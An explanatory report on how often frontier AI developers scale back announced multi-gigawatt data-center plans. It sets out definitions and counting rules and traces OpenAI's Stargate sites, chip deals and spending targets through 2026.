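# How often frontier AI developers scale back announced multi-gigawatt data-center plans

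## How AI developers announce and obtain power for data centers

A data center is one or more buildings that house computers and their electrical and cooling equipment. AI companies describe the size of their newest sites by power rather than floor space, usually in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, or a thousand megawatts (MW). Since January 2025, the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, have announced many gigawatt-scale sites. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Many of their plans depend on cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which build or lease data centers and rent out the computing inside. Some of the plans have since shrunk, moved or disappeared. The significance of such a change depends on what the company had when it made the announcement, which can range from an informal agreement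 to a partly built data center.

### What a gigawatt buys

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that a 1 GW data center draws as much electricity as about a million American homes. The hub, run by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, is a public database that tracks large AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements.

The best guide to how many chips a data center needs comes from NVIDIA, the dominant supplier. *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, published by NVIDIA, gives about 1.5 million of its processors for 4.25 GW at an Ohio campus that OpenAI is leasing, or roughly 350,000 per gigawatt. NVIDIA expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue each time a new generation of machines is installed there, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt.

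Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a lower figure than NVIDIA's. It estimates a total capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. Epoch AI applies one cost per watt to every generation of hardware, while NVIDIA is describing systems it hopes to sell from 2028 onward and has an incentive to give a high figure. By either estimate, the machines cost far more than the buildings, and a developer can commit to a building years before it orders the machines.

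Epoch AI estimates that a typical 1 GW data center owned by a large American cloud operator costs about $8.5 billion a year, counting electricity, staff, taxes and the purchase costs spread over the life of the equipment. The estimate rises to about $13 billion if the servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt, a developer that announces 5 GW is taking on roughly $42 billion a year.

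### Why the same campus has two sizes

IT power is the power that the computers alone need. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for a particular site. Across the 99 sites in its database, Epoch AI counts 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Both figures are capacities, and actual consumption averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity because machines sit idle or go down for maintenance.

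The Ohio campus shows how easily generation capacity and computing capacity get mixed up. Kirkland & Ellis' press release *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) describes a "10 GW data center" in one sentence and OpenAI as the customer for "8 IT-GW" in the next. According to NVIDIA (2026), the builders plan at least 10 GW of new generation, which yields 8 GW for the computers. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* refers back to the publication's March 2026 coverage of a 10 GW campus. Comparing those two headlines would wrongly suggest a 20 percent cut.

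Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figure for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so a modest drop in an outside estimate is weak evidence that a company has changed its plans.

### Building, leasing and buying

A developer can build its own site. Meta owns and uses its Prometheus campus in Ohio, and xAI built Colossus 2 in Memphis. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI got power there quickly by installing natural gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Building gives a developer the most control, including the freedom to stop without asking a landlord, but it takes a great deal of money. Anthropic, which had relied on Amazon and Google, moved partly toward this approach in November 2025, when it announced a $50 billion plan for its own American campuses with the computing firm Fluidstack, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic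 Lines Up $50B Data Center Spree* (2025).

Under a lease, a specialist company builds and owns the campus, and the developer rents the space, often for 15 or 20 years. The Ohio agreement is OpenAI's first direct lease of a whole campus, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. The landlord borrows against the tenant's promise to pay, so lenders care whether the tenant will stay solvent for the whole lease. NVIDIA says it is acting as a partial guarantor because AI labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit histories can support.

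Developers have obtained most of their capacity so far the third way, by buying computing from a company that already has the site. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on Oracle's cloud at Abilene, Texas, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Anthropic uses chips that Amazon owns at New Carlisle, Indiana. The seller can also be a rival. In May 2026, Anthropic signed a deal for all the computing at a Memphis site that SpaceX owns, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Epoch AI cautions that the arrangement at a site is often secret. A cloud company can therefore shrink a project without the public learning which developer, if any, has lost capacity.

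### From headline to running machines

The steps below overlap, and their order varies by project. Developers also take large campuses through these steps in phases, so the first buildings may be running before the developer has land for the last ones.

A **letter of intent** is a short document in which two companies set out the deal they hope to sign. Usually only the side terms are binding, such as confidentiality or a promise not to negotiate with others for a few months. Either company can walk away with little consequence beyond embarrassment, yet news outlets often first report a gigawatt figure at this stage.

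The builder needs site control, which is a legal right to the land. It commonly pays a fee for an option to buy or lease the land by a certain date. The landowner has to honor the option, but the builder can let it lapse and lose the fee. Even a company that buys the land outright can back out fairly easily, since land is a small part of the total cost and can be resold.

To get grid power for a data center, the builder asks a utility to study a connection. This request costs little compared with construction, so it is weak evidence that a data center will follow. The service agreement that follows a study is stronger evidence, because the customer typically pays for grid upgrades and may accept a take-or-pay clause, under which it pays whether or not it uses the capacity. For example, a company that reserves 1,000 MW with an 80 percent minimum pays for 800 MW even in a month when it draws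 300 MW. Long leases and cloud contracts can contain similar clauses. A customer bound by one saves little by leaving, so it has a strong reason to find another user for the capacity instead.

Some builders generate their own power, at least at first, to get data centers running sooner. The plan for Abilene was to start with on-site natural gas and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that a data center's shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets, and cites the property firm JLL for an average wait for power of four years. At the Ohio campus, the first 800 MW can use the local utility's existing equipment, but further capacity needs new power plants and transmission lines, so the first phase of a campus like this is much more certain than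 the rest.

**Permits.** A permit allows a company to build but does not oblige it to, and regulators can refuse one or attach conditions. Permits are still useful to outsiders. Backup diesel generators need air-quality approval, and Epoch AI often works out a site's intended size from the number and size of generators listed in the application. Plans in old permits can become outdated.

Lenders can back out until the loan agreement closes, and even then they generally release money in stages as the builder meets conditions. A 20-year lease on an unbuilt campus is a binding contract that helps the landlord borrow, but the tenant's largest obligations may not start for years, until the landlord delivers. OpenAI (2026) says it will begin paying for the Ohio site only as completed capacity becomes available, and that development still depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews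 and financing. A Wall Street Journal report, which ran in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, cites people familiar with the deal as saying that NVIDIA's guarantee covers finished data centers but not those under construction.

**Equipment orders.** Turbines, transformers and cooling equipment have long lead times, and manufacturers usually want deposits. A buyer that cancels may lose its deposit, but while equipment is scarce it can often send the order to another site or resell it. Chips come late in the project and make up most of the cost. Because they are portable, ordering them commits a developer to spending money but not to a particular site.

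Once construction has started, an owner that stops must pay contractors for completed work and often a cancellation charge. Some owners still stop, as Microsoft did in January 2025 when it paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Epoch AI interpreted the pause as a sign of a longer schedule.

In the energizing stage, the utility or on-site plant delivers power, technicians test the systems, and the machines start. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, others when the first cluster of computers is working. From this stage on, a developer that no longer wants the capacity usually can't cancel and has to sublet it or pay for it while it sits idle.

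### One campus, four sizes

In a hypothetical project, a developer announces a 2 GW campus in a press release. It has leased 1.2 GW and has an option on the other 0.8 GW. The landlord is constructing buildings that will use 0.6 GW, and finished buildings with 0.2 GW of capacity are already running. All figures are facility power.

| What the developer can truthfully call it | Size | What the figure rests on |
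|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2.0 GW | The press release |
| Contracted | 1.2 GW | The signed lease |
| Under construction | 0.6 GW | Crews on site |
| Online | 0.2 GW | Machines with power |

If the developer lets the option lapse, the announced size falls by 40 percent without anyone breaking a contract or stopping construction. If the landlord pauses construction for six months, satellite images will show a stalled site, but the announced and contracted sizes will not change.

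A campus can be described as fully operational when only part of its planned power is running. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described the New Carlisle campus that way in October 2025, when seven of 30 planned buildings were reportedly running and 2.2 GW was planned. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists 398 MW of IT power there at that date, or around 480 MW for the whole facility, a little over a fifth of the plan. Power counted as "secured" may also not be online yet. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. Seven months later, its flagship site, Abilene, had about 824 MW of IT power online, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

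### How long a gigawatt takes

Epoch AI found in November 2025 that the sites it tracked took, or were projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. The one-year figure was xAI's own target for Colossus 2. Epoch AI counts construction as starting with visible land clearing or the first building work, so these figures exclude the months or years a company spends acquiring land, getting permits and waiting in the queue for power.

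Later progress at two sites provides a check on the projections. New Carlisle began clearing land in February 2024 and had 910 MW of IT power in March 2026, or about 1.1 GW for the whole facility at Epoch AI's usual multiplier of 1.2. That was a little over two years after the start and two months after the date Epoch AI had projected. According to Epoch AI's dated record, Colossus 2 went from 239 MW of IT power in mid-January 2026 to 946 MW in mid-June, so its facility power passed 1 GW between those dates. Even if that happened in June, the build took less than a year and a half.

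Epoch AI had predicted that five sites would probably pass 1 GW between January and July 2026: New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Abilene, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's campus at Fayetteville, Georgia, which it had marked as borderline. According to its latest figures, the first three have done so. Prometheus has 676 MW of IT power and the Microsoft campus, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta, has 636 MW. Neither reaches 1 GW of facility power, even with the higher multiplier of 1.4. Slow construction may not fully explain the shortfall, because Epoch AI also revises its estimates as better images and permits become available.

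### Base rates and reference classes

Forecasters approach questions of this kind by starting from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The cases judged comparable are called the reference class. Here the reference class is those five sites, which Epoch AI expected to reach 1 GW by July 2026. Three of them had reached 1 GW by early December, so the base rate is 60 percent. Someone forecasting a similar site due in the next few months could start from 60 percent and then adjust for what they know about that site. The estimate is rough because, with only five sites, one different outcome would have made it 40 or 80 percent.

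The rate depends on which projects are counted and on what counts as scaling back. Epoch AI adds a planned data center to its database only when construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, so the database omits projects abandoned at the letter-of-intent stage. A 60 percent rate from that database would overstate the odds for a campus that has only been announced. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta missed the date, but both have kept growing, and lateness at the same planned size is a delay rather than a scale-back. Abilene made the date, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites it as the site where OpenAI pulled out of an expansion. Two of the five sites were late, and at least one that was on time had planned capacity abandoned.

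## Deciding what counts as a scale-back

For the five sites that Epoch AI expected to pass 1 GW by July 2026, the scale-back rate is at least 20 percent if only lost capacity counts, and at least 60 percent if delays count too. The gap is wider in a larger sample. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers 250 projects above 100 MW that companies proposed between 2021 and 2024. Companies had cancelled 3 percent of them, and another 48 percent were delayed, stalled or uncertain.

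Loose wording can also distort a forecast. FutureSearch's *Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures* (2026) gave a 13 percent chance of a pullback by the end of the year, although it found in August that spending was accelerating. Part of that 13 percent came from the wording of the question, which, read literally, could count three or more cancelled projects as a pullback even if total spending was still rising.

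The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of the forecasting website Metaculus tells question writers to imagine giving their question to someone who can see the future, and to ask whether that person could answer it definitively. "Will OpenAI scale back its data centers?" fails this test because that person might see OpenAI move a campus from one state to another and still not know whether to answer yes.

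### Seven kinds of change

An announced plan is a site or procurement deal with a publicly stated capacity in gigawatts and a named developer as its user. The table sorts changes to these plans and cuts to a developer's overall target, which are often announced without naming a site.

| Kind of change | What happens | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The developer gives up the whole plan | Yes | Yes |
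| Cut in size | The site stays but loses a quarter or more of its capacity | Yes | Yes |
| Indefinite pause | Work stops and the developer gives no new date | Yes | Yes |
| Relocation | The developer gives up a quarter or more of the capacity at one site and places it at another | No | Yes |
| Delay | The same capacity arrives at the same site later | No | No |
| Change of partner or financing | A new builder, landlord or lender takes over the same plan | No | No |
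| Cut in a company-wide target | The developer lowers its total, often without naming a site | Listed apart | Listed apart |

Withdrawing a permit application is different from withdrawing a plan. *Data Center Dataset Schema and Definitions* (Scollard) describes how the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie separates projects that the developer cancelled, projects that the developer pulled from the regulatory process, and projects that regulators rejected. In the table above, only a cancellation counts as a withdrawal, because a company can reapply after pulling a project from the process or having it rejected. Oracle withdrew its gas turbine applications for a New Mexico campus in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells there instead.

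Silence is harder to classify. If a reactor shows no visible progress for two years, Global Energy Monitor, which tracks nuclear plants around the world, infers that the company has shelved it. After four years, it infers that the company has cancelled it. It keeps these inferred cases separate from announced ones. Data centers have been on this scale for less than two years, so a two-year rule would catch almost nothing yet. Neither count includes scale-backs inferred from silence, so both will miss plans that a developer has quietly abandoned.

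When a data-center builder pauses a project, it doesn't necessarily mean that an AI developer has scaled back. For example, the builder Crusoe paused a Wyoming project after failing to win customers including Google (Collins, 2026, *Crusoe said it had "paused" a plan*), but that alone doesn't show that Google cut anything.

Company-wide targets need their own list because many are in dollars, which don't convert cleanly into gigawatts. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a $100 billion cut would remove about 2.6 GW of new data centers. If the money was for running costs and equipment spread over its life, at $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year, the same cut would remove one gigawatt for almost 12 years. Listing a target cut with the sites it affects would also count the same gigawatts twice.

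### The strict and broad counts

The strict count includes announced plans for at least 2 GW that the developer has confirmed withdrawing, pausing with no new date, or cutting by at least a quarter. The broad count lowers the minimum to 1 GW, also includes relocations, and allows credible press reports that the developer doesn't deny in place of confirmation.

The minimum is 2 GW because the question is about multi-gigawatt plans. Few plans are that large, so adding or removing one case can change the strict rate a great deal. The broad count has more cases, but the evidence is weaker and the projects are smaller.

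The one-quarter threshold is a judgment call. It is high enough to exclude rounding and small redesigns, but reporting facility power first and IT power later can still look like a 29 percent cut. The two figures therefore have to use the same measure. Outside estimates are too imprecise to establish a cut.

A cut is best measured from the highest firm figure that the developer has announced. If a developer reduces a 4 GW plan to 3.2 GW and later to 2.5 GW, each step is a cut of less than 25 percent, but the total cut is 38 percent.

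The strict count includes a change only if the developer confirms it in a press release, a regulatory filing or an on-the-record statement. Confirmation from a partner isn't enough. After news outlets reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped an expansion at Abilene, Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" while a fake confirmation from an OpenAI employee circulated online, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026). Developers have little reason to confirm bad news, so the strict count will probably be too low.

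For the broad count, a press report is credible if the outlet did its own reporting and cites documents or people with direct knowledge. Several outlets repeating one story count as one report. A company that declines to comment or says it remains interested has not denied the report. For example, OpenAI reportedly paused its Stargate UK project in April 2026 but says it is still exploring the project, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026).

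### Why delays don't count

Counting delays as scale-backs would push the rate toward one half, but the rate would then mostly measure how optimistic the original dates were. In spring 2026, several outlets claimed that half of the American capacity due that year would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced this claim to an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that only about 5 GW of an expected 12 GW was under construction. They argue that the estimate relies on announcements whose dates were never realistic. For instance, some published estimates had all 1.2 GW of Cloudburst, a Texas campus, arriving in 2026, when only 50 MW was planned for that year.

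Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast, so they have a commercial reason to criticize other people's numbers. But Sightline's data also suggests that delays are the main problem. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media, and its first survey covered 777 projects.

Some delays turn into cancellations, so tracking them gives forecasters an early warning. The case table therefore records delays but does not add them to either count.

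Some published tallies mix delays with cancellations. Fortune (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 data-center projects in 2025, and separately that 25 were cancelled that year. A rate taken from such a tally depends on which number it uses.

### Why relocations count only once

Leaving out relocations altogether would mislead anyone forecasting a particular site. When a developer moves 1 GW from Texas to Ohio, the Texas town and its utility lose all of that planned capacity. But including relocations in the strict count would overstate scale-backs, since the developer still plans to have the same total capacity.

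Outsiders often have to take the developer's word that capacity has moved. OpenAI's Sachin Katti said of Abilene that the company "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations," as TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reported. The rules accept a statement like this even if it names no new site, because companies often keep site negotiations secret. Since this makes it easy for developers to stay out of the strict count, it helps to check later whether a replacement site has appeared.

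### Options and possible expansions

Companies often pursue more sites than they need. Latitude Media describes developers announcing several projects at once to see which can get permits and power fastest. Dropping the slower ones is part of that strategy, so counting each dropped project as a scale-back would overstate how often companies cut their plans.

Ohio shows how large the error could be. Data centers' requests to the utility AEP Ohio fell from 30 GW to 5.6 GW after new rules required firmer commitments, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. In September 2025, the utility's parent company reported 38 GW in the queue, with only 13.0 GW from projects that had paid a non-refundable study fee (AEP, 2025).

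For this reason, both counts use only firm figures. A figure is firm if the developer presents it as the size of the plan, rather than as a possible expansion or something under discussion. "Up to 5 GW" counts as 5 GW, since that is the size the developer publicized. Both counts rely on announcements because outsiders rarely see the contracts. The hypothetical 2 GW campus described earlier would enter the strict count if its developer let the option lapse and confirmed the change, because the press release gave 2 GW as the size.

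### Companies and dates

The main list covers the five frontier developers, including xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each plan counts under the company that will use the computing, so a campus Amazon builds for Anthropic is an Anthropic plan. The user isn't always public. Epoch AI lists users for only about three-quarters of the sites in its database and labels each user confident, likely or speculative. A site with only a speculative user stays off the main list.

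This report lists Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle separately. In early 2025, analysts at the bank TD Cowen said that Microsoft had given up several data-center leases and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. Microsoft said only that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure, according to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. A combined list would include a scale-back by Microsoft even where another company on the list had taken over the lease.

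Restricting the lists to these eight companies leaves out some very large failures. Uko (2026), in *Blackstone-owned QTS abandons planned world's largest data center campus*, reported that the data-center company QTS abandoned a 2,100-acre campus in Virginia in July 2026 after years of lawsuits. That case is evidence about local opposition, but not about how often OpenAI or Meta scales back its plans.

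The period runs from 1 January 2025 to 5 December 2026. Plans announced earlier are included if they were still active when it began, such as Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which Uptime Institute dates to December 2024. Each case is classified by its status on the last day, so a pause counts as a delay if the developer had set a new date for the same capacity by then. A few pauses from late 2026 may later turn out to be delays, because developers have had less time to set new dates.

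### Plans, developer-years or gigawatts

Suppose the five developers had 20 plans totaling 60 GW, and three of the plans lost 1 GW each. There are three ways to state the rate:

- **Per plan:** 3 of 20, or 15 percent. This suits a question about one particular campus, but it treats a plan announced last month like one that has been exposed to trouble for two years.
- **Per developer-year:** five developers over 1.93 years make about 9.6 developer-years, so the rate is about 0.3 scale-backs per developer-year. This suits a question such as "Will Meta scale back a plan in 2027?" It ignores the fact that a developer with ten plans has more to cut than a developer with one.
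- **Per gigawatt:** 3 of 60, or 5 percent. This suits a question about total capacity, but a single 8 GW campus can dominate the result.

The same capacity should be counted only once. If a developer signs a 5 GW deal and later names a 2 GW site that will supply part of it, the site is one plan and the remaining 3 GW is another. Naming the site is not a scale-back, because the deal still totals 5 GW.

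### Four invented cases

A developer announces a 3 GW campus in Kansas that could later grow to 5 GW, then says it will stop at 2.2 GW. The firm figure is 3 GW, so the cut is 27 percent and the case counts as strict. Measured from 5 GW, the cut would be 56 percent.

A newspaper cites three people involved in a 2.4 GW project in Georgia who say the developer has abandoned it. The developer declines to comment. The broad count includes this as a withdrawal, and the strict count would too if the developer confirmed it.

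A developer gives up a 1.5 GW site in Nevada and announces that it will build 2 GW in Utah instead. Although the developer's total has grown, this relocation still counts as a scale-back, but only in the broad sense.

A lender leaves a 2 GW project in Iowa, another lender replaces it, and the opening slips from 2027 to 2029. In the same week, the developer lowers its company-wide target for 2030 from 30 GW to 25 GW. The campus goes in neither count. The lower target goes on the separate list, unless the developer says which sites will lose capacity.

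These would appear in the case table as follows. The GW column gives the highest firm figure and the capacity remaining at the site. "Stage" is the furthest point the affected capacity had reached, which may be well behind the rest of the campus.

| Plan | Date | GW | Stage | What changed | Who confirmed it | Kind | Strict or broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | March 2026 | 3.0 → 2.2 | Contracted | Final buildings dropped | Developer | Cut in size | Strict |
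| Georgia | May 2026 | 2.4 → 0 | Announced | Project abandoned | Press report, not denied | Withdrawal | Broad |
| Nevada | August 2026 | 1.5 → 0 | Announced | Capacity moved to Utah | Developer | Relocation | Broad |
| Iowa | October 2026 | 2.0 → 2.0 | Under construction | New lender, opening two years later | Developer | Delay; change of financing | Neither |

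## OpenAI's announced plans and what became of them

OpenAI pulled back from three data-center projects in the spring of 2026. It dropped an expansion in Texas and paused a project in northern England, and Microsoft took the capacity it had wanted in Norway. The three projects totaled less than 1 GW. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI signed contracts for more than 3 GW elsewhere, and in August it leased a campus of about 8 GW. Under the rules above, none of the three belongs in the strict count, and only the Texas expansion might belong in the broad one.

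### The Stargate launch

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The other initial shareholders were Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. Work had begun in Texas, but the partners were still looking at sites elsewhere and had not finalized their agreements.

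The Stargate launch announcement contains no figure in gigawatts, but OpenAI's later accounts date a 10 GW commitment to January 2025. In its September update, OpenAI (2025) referred to a "10-gigawatt commitment we announced in January," and in April 2026 it gave 2029 as the deadline. The 10 GW figure is at least consistent with the $500 billion budget, which works out at $50 billion per gigawatt, somewhat above Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a site complete with chips. Stargate began as a company-wide target, so a cut to it would go on the separate list.

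In May 2025, OpenAI announced a 1 GW project in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE. In July, it agreed with Oracle to develop up to 4.5 GW of additional capacity in the United States, and valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years.

### The five sites of September 2025

On 23 September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five new sites, chosen from more than 300 proposals. Oracle would develop three, in Shackelford County, Texas, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and at a Midwest location later identified as Wisconsin. SoftBank would develop the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. Including the campus already under construction in Abilene, Texas, and some projects with the cloud company CoreWeave, OpenAI put total planned capacity at nearly 7 GW and investment at more than $400 billion over three years.

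OpenAI gave only combined capacities for the five sites. It said that Oracle's three, together with a "potential expansion of 600 megawatts" near Abilene, could deliver over 5.5 GW, and that SoftBank's two could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. These figures add up to 7 GW without counting the 1.2 GW at Abilene, so they probably overlap with capacity that OpenAI had announced earlier.

The September announcement has no figure for the Wisconsin campus, so nobody could use it to show that the campus had shrunk, even by a third. Outside trackers provide some of the missing detail. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed that campus as under construction in September 2026, with Oracle owning the chips and OpenAI using them. Epoch AI expects it to hold the equivalent of about 5.1 million NVIDIA H100 chips by the end of 2028.

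OpenAI also said in September that it was on course to secure the whole 10 GW by the end of 2025, well ahead of 2029.

### The chip agreements

That same month, OpenAI signed a letter of intent with NVIDIA to deploy at least 10 GW of NVIDIA's systems, and NVIDIA planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI announced two more agreements, one for 6 GW of AMD processors and one for 10 GW of custom chips that it would design with Broadcom.

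The three agreements total 26 GW, but adding that to the capacity of OpenAI's separately announced sites would count some capacity twice, because some of the chips will go into those sites. Each agreement therefore counts as a plan, minus any capacity that OpenAI assigns to named sites.

By March 2026, NVIDIA had invested $30 billion in OpenAI instead of the announced $100 billion, according to *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* (Tangermann, 2026). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the investment "might be the last" before OpenAI went public.

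The 70 percent cut was to NVIDIA's investment, and OpenAI has not said that it will deploy less than 10 GW of NVIDIA's hardware. This report therefore treats the case as a change of financing and includes it in neither count. This classification is debatable, because NVIDIA's money was supposed to help pay for the 10 GW and the letter of intent never bound either company to build anything. The Ohio campus that OpenAI leased in August supports the classification, because it will use only NVIDIA's machines and, at 8 GW, could supply most of the 10 GW by itself.

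### The spending target

OpenAI's company-wide spending figure fell in February 2026 and rose again in July. In November 2025, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February, OpenAI told investors that its target was about $600 billion by 2030. By late July the figure was $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*.

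In September, the Financial Times reported on a presentation that OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. The presentation put spending on computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that this is 43 percent above the February target, but that the July figure may include infrastructure that the February one left out.

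| Date of figure | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Commitments over eight years | Altman, on X |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute, to 2030 | OpenAI, to investors |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Compute, to 2030 | Hess |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 | Stan, citing the Financial Times |

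The February change cut a company-wide target, so it goes on the separate list. OpenAI didn't say which sites, if any, would lose capacity. The cut is smaller than the totals suggest because they cover different periods. Spending $1.4 trillion over eight years averages $175 billion a year, and $600 billion over about five years averages about $120 billion a year.

Neither count would reflect a change in OpenAI's cash needs, which fell over the summer while its spending rose. In the July presentation, OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion projected in May. Stan attributes the drop to partners paying for much of the construction. A falling cash forecast is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI is planning fewer data centers.

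In early December, the German stock-market article *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock* still valued the computing that suppliers had promised OpenAI through the end of the decade at about $750 billion, around 15 times the company's annual revenue. Much of that total is in the order books of Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon.

### The Abilene expansion

Abilene is Stargate's first campus. Crusoe, a data-center builder, is constructing eight buildings there with a combined capacity of about 1.2 GW. Oracle operates the buildings and OpenAI uses them. The planned expansion would have added about 600 MW nearby and taken the site toward 2 GW.

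On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that the companies had given up on the expansion after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information gave a different main reason: electricity for the new buildings was about a year away, and by then NVIDIA would be selling a better generation of chips.

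On 9 March Oracle called the coverage wrong, but the details it gave concerned only the existing campus and the 4.5 GW agreement, for which it said it had completed the leasing. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) quotes Ed Ludlow, one of the Bloomberg reporters, as replying that the companies "are not moving ahead with the planned expansion lease." Ludlow agreed that the 4.5 GW deal was on track and mentioned a new site near Detroit. Both statements can be true because nobody had signed the expansion lease.

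OpenAI settled the matter when Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, confirmed that the capacity would go to other, unnamed locations.

NVIDIA reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the Abilene land intended for OpenAI's expansion and approached Meta about leasing it, partly to keep AMD's chips out. On 27 March, Crusoe announced that Microsoft would take the land. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*, reports that Crusoe will build two buildings for Microsoft and a 900 MW power plant beside them, bringing the complex to ten buildings and 2.1 GW. The complex will be slightly larger than it would have been with OpenAI's expansion.

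Whether the change at Abilene counts as a scale-back depends on whether the 600 MW was a firm plan. OpenAI confirmed the change, and 600 MW is a third of the 1.8 GW that the enlarged site would have had, so it passes the one-quarter threshold. Because OpenAI says it moved the capacity, the change would count as a relocation, which only the broad count includes. But both counts use firm figures, and OpenAI had described the 600 MW as a "potential expansion." On that reading, Abilene's firm size was always 1.2 GW and has not been reduced.

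This report leaves Abilene out of both counts and marks it as arguable, because a rule about firm figures is only useful if it holds in the cases that attract the most attention. There is a reasonable argument for counting it, since OpenAI included the 600 MW in the 5.5 GW that it publicized in September 2025, and readers would have taken the larger number as the plan. Among the five sites that Epoch AI expected to reach 1 GW by July 2026, leaving it out lowers the scale-back rate from at least 20 percent to possibly zero.

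The dropped lease also left the Oracle agreement at 4.5 GW. Anyone counting that agreement as a plan should record no change to it.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI, NVIDIA and Nscale, a British data-center builder, announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. The plan was worded cautiously from the start. According to Computer Weekly, Nscale said that OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 NVIDIA chips in early 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. Offtake means agreeing to buy capacity that someone else builds.

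The partners gave the plan's size in chips, so its power has to be estimated. Nscale's other flagship project, a supercomputer for Microsoft in Essex, was to use 23,040 NVIDIA chips and draw 50 MW, or a little over 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 8,000 chips would need about 17 MW and 31,000 would need about 67 MW. Newer chips may draw more, but even at several times that rate Stargate UK would use far less than 1 GW.

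Stargate UK is often mentioned alongside a much larger figure, the 1.1 GW of capacity that the British government says is planned for the surrounding "AI Growth Zone" in north-east England. The zone has several investors, so counting Stargate UK as a 1.1 GW plan would exaggerate its size at least sixteenfold.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would "move forward when the right conditions" on regulation and energy costs allowed. Bloomberg also linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to rein in spending before a stock-market listing. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no timeline. The project was still on hold in October, and IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI had not taken up the NVIDIA chips it had lined up.

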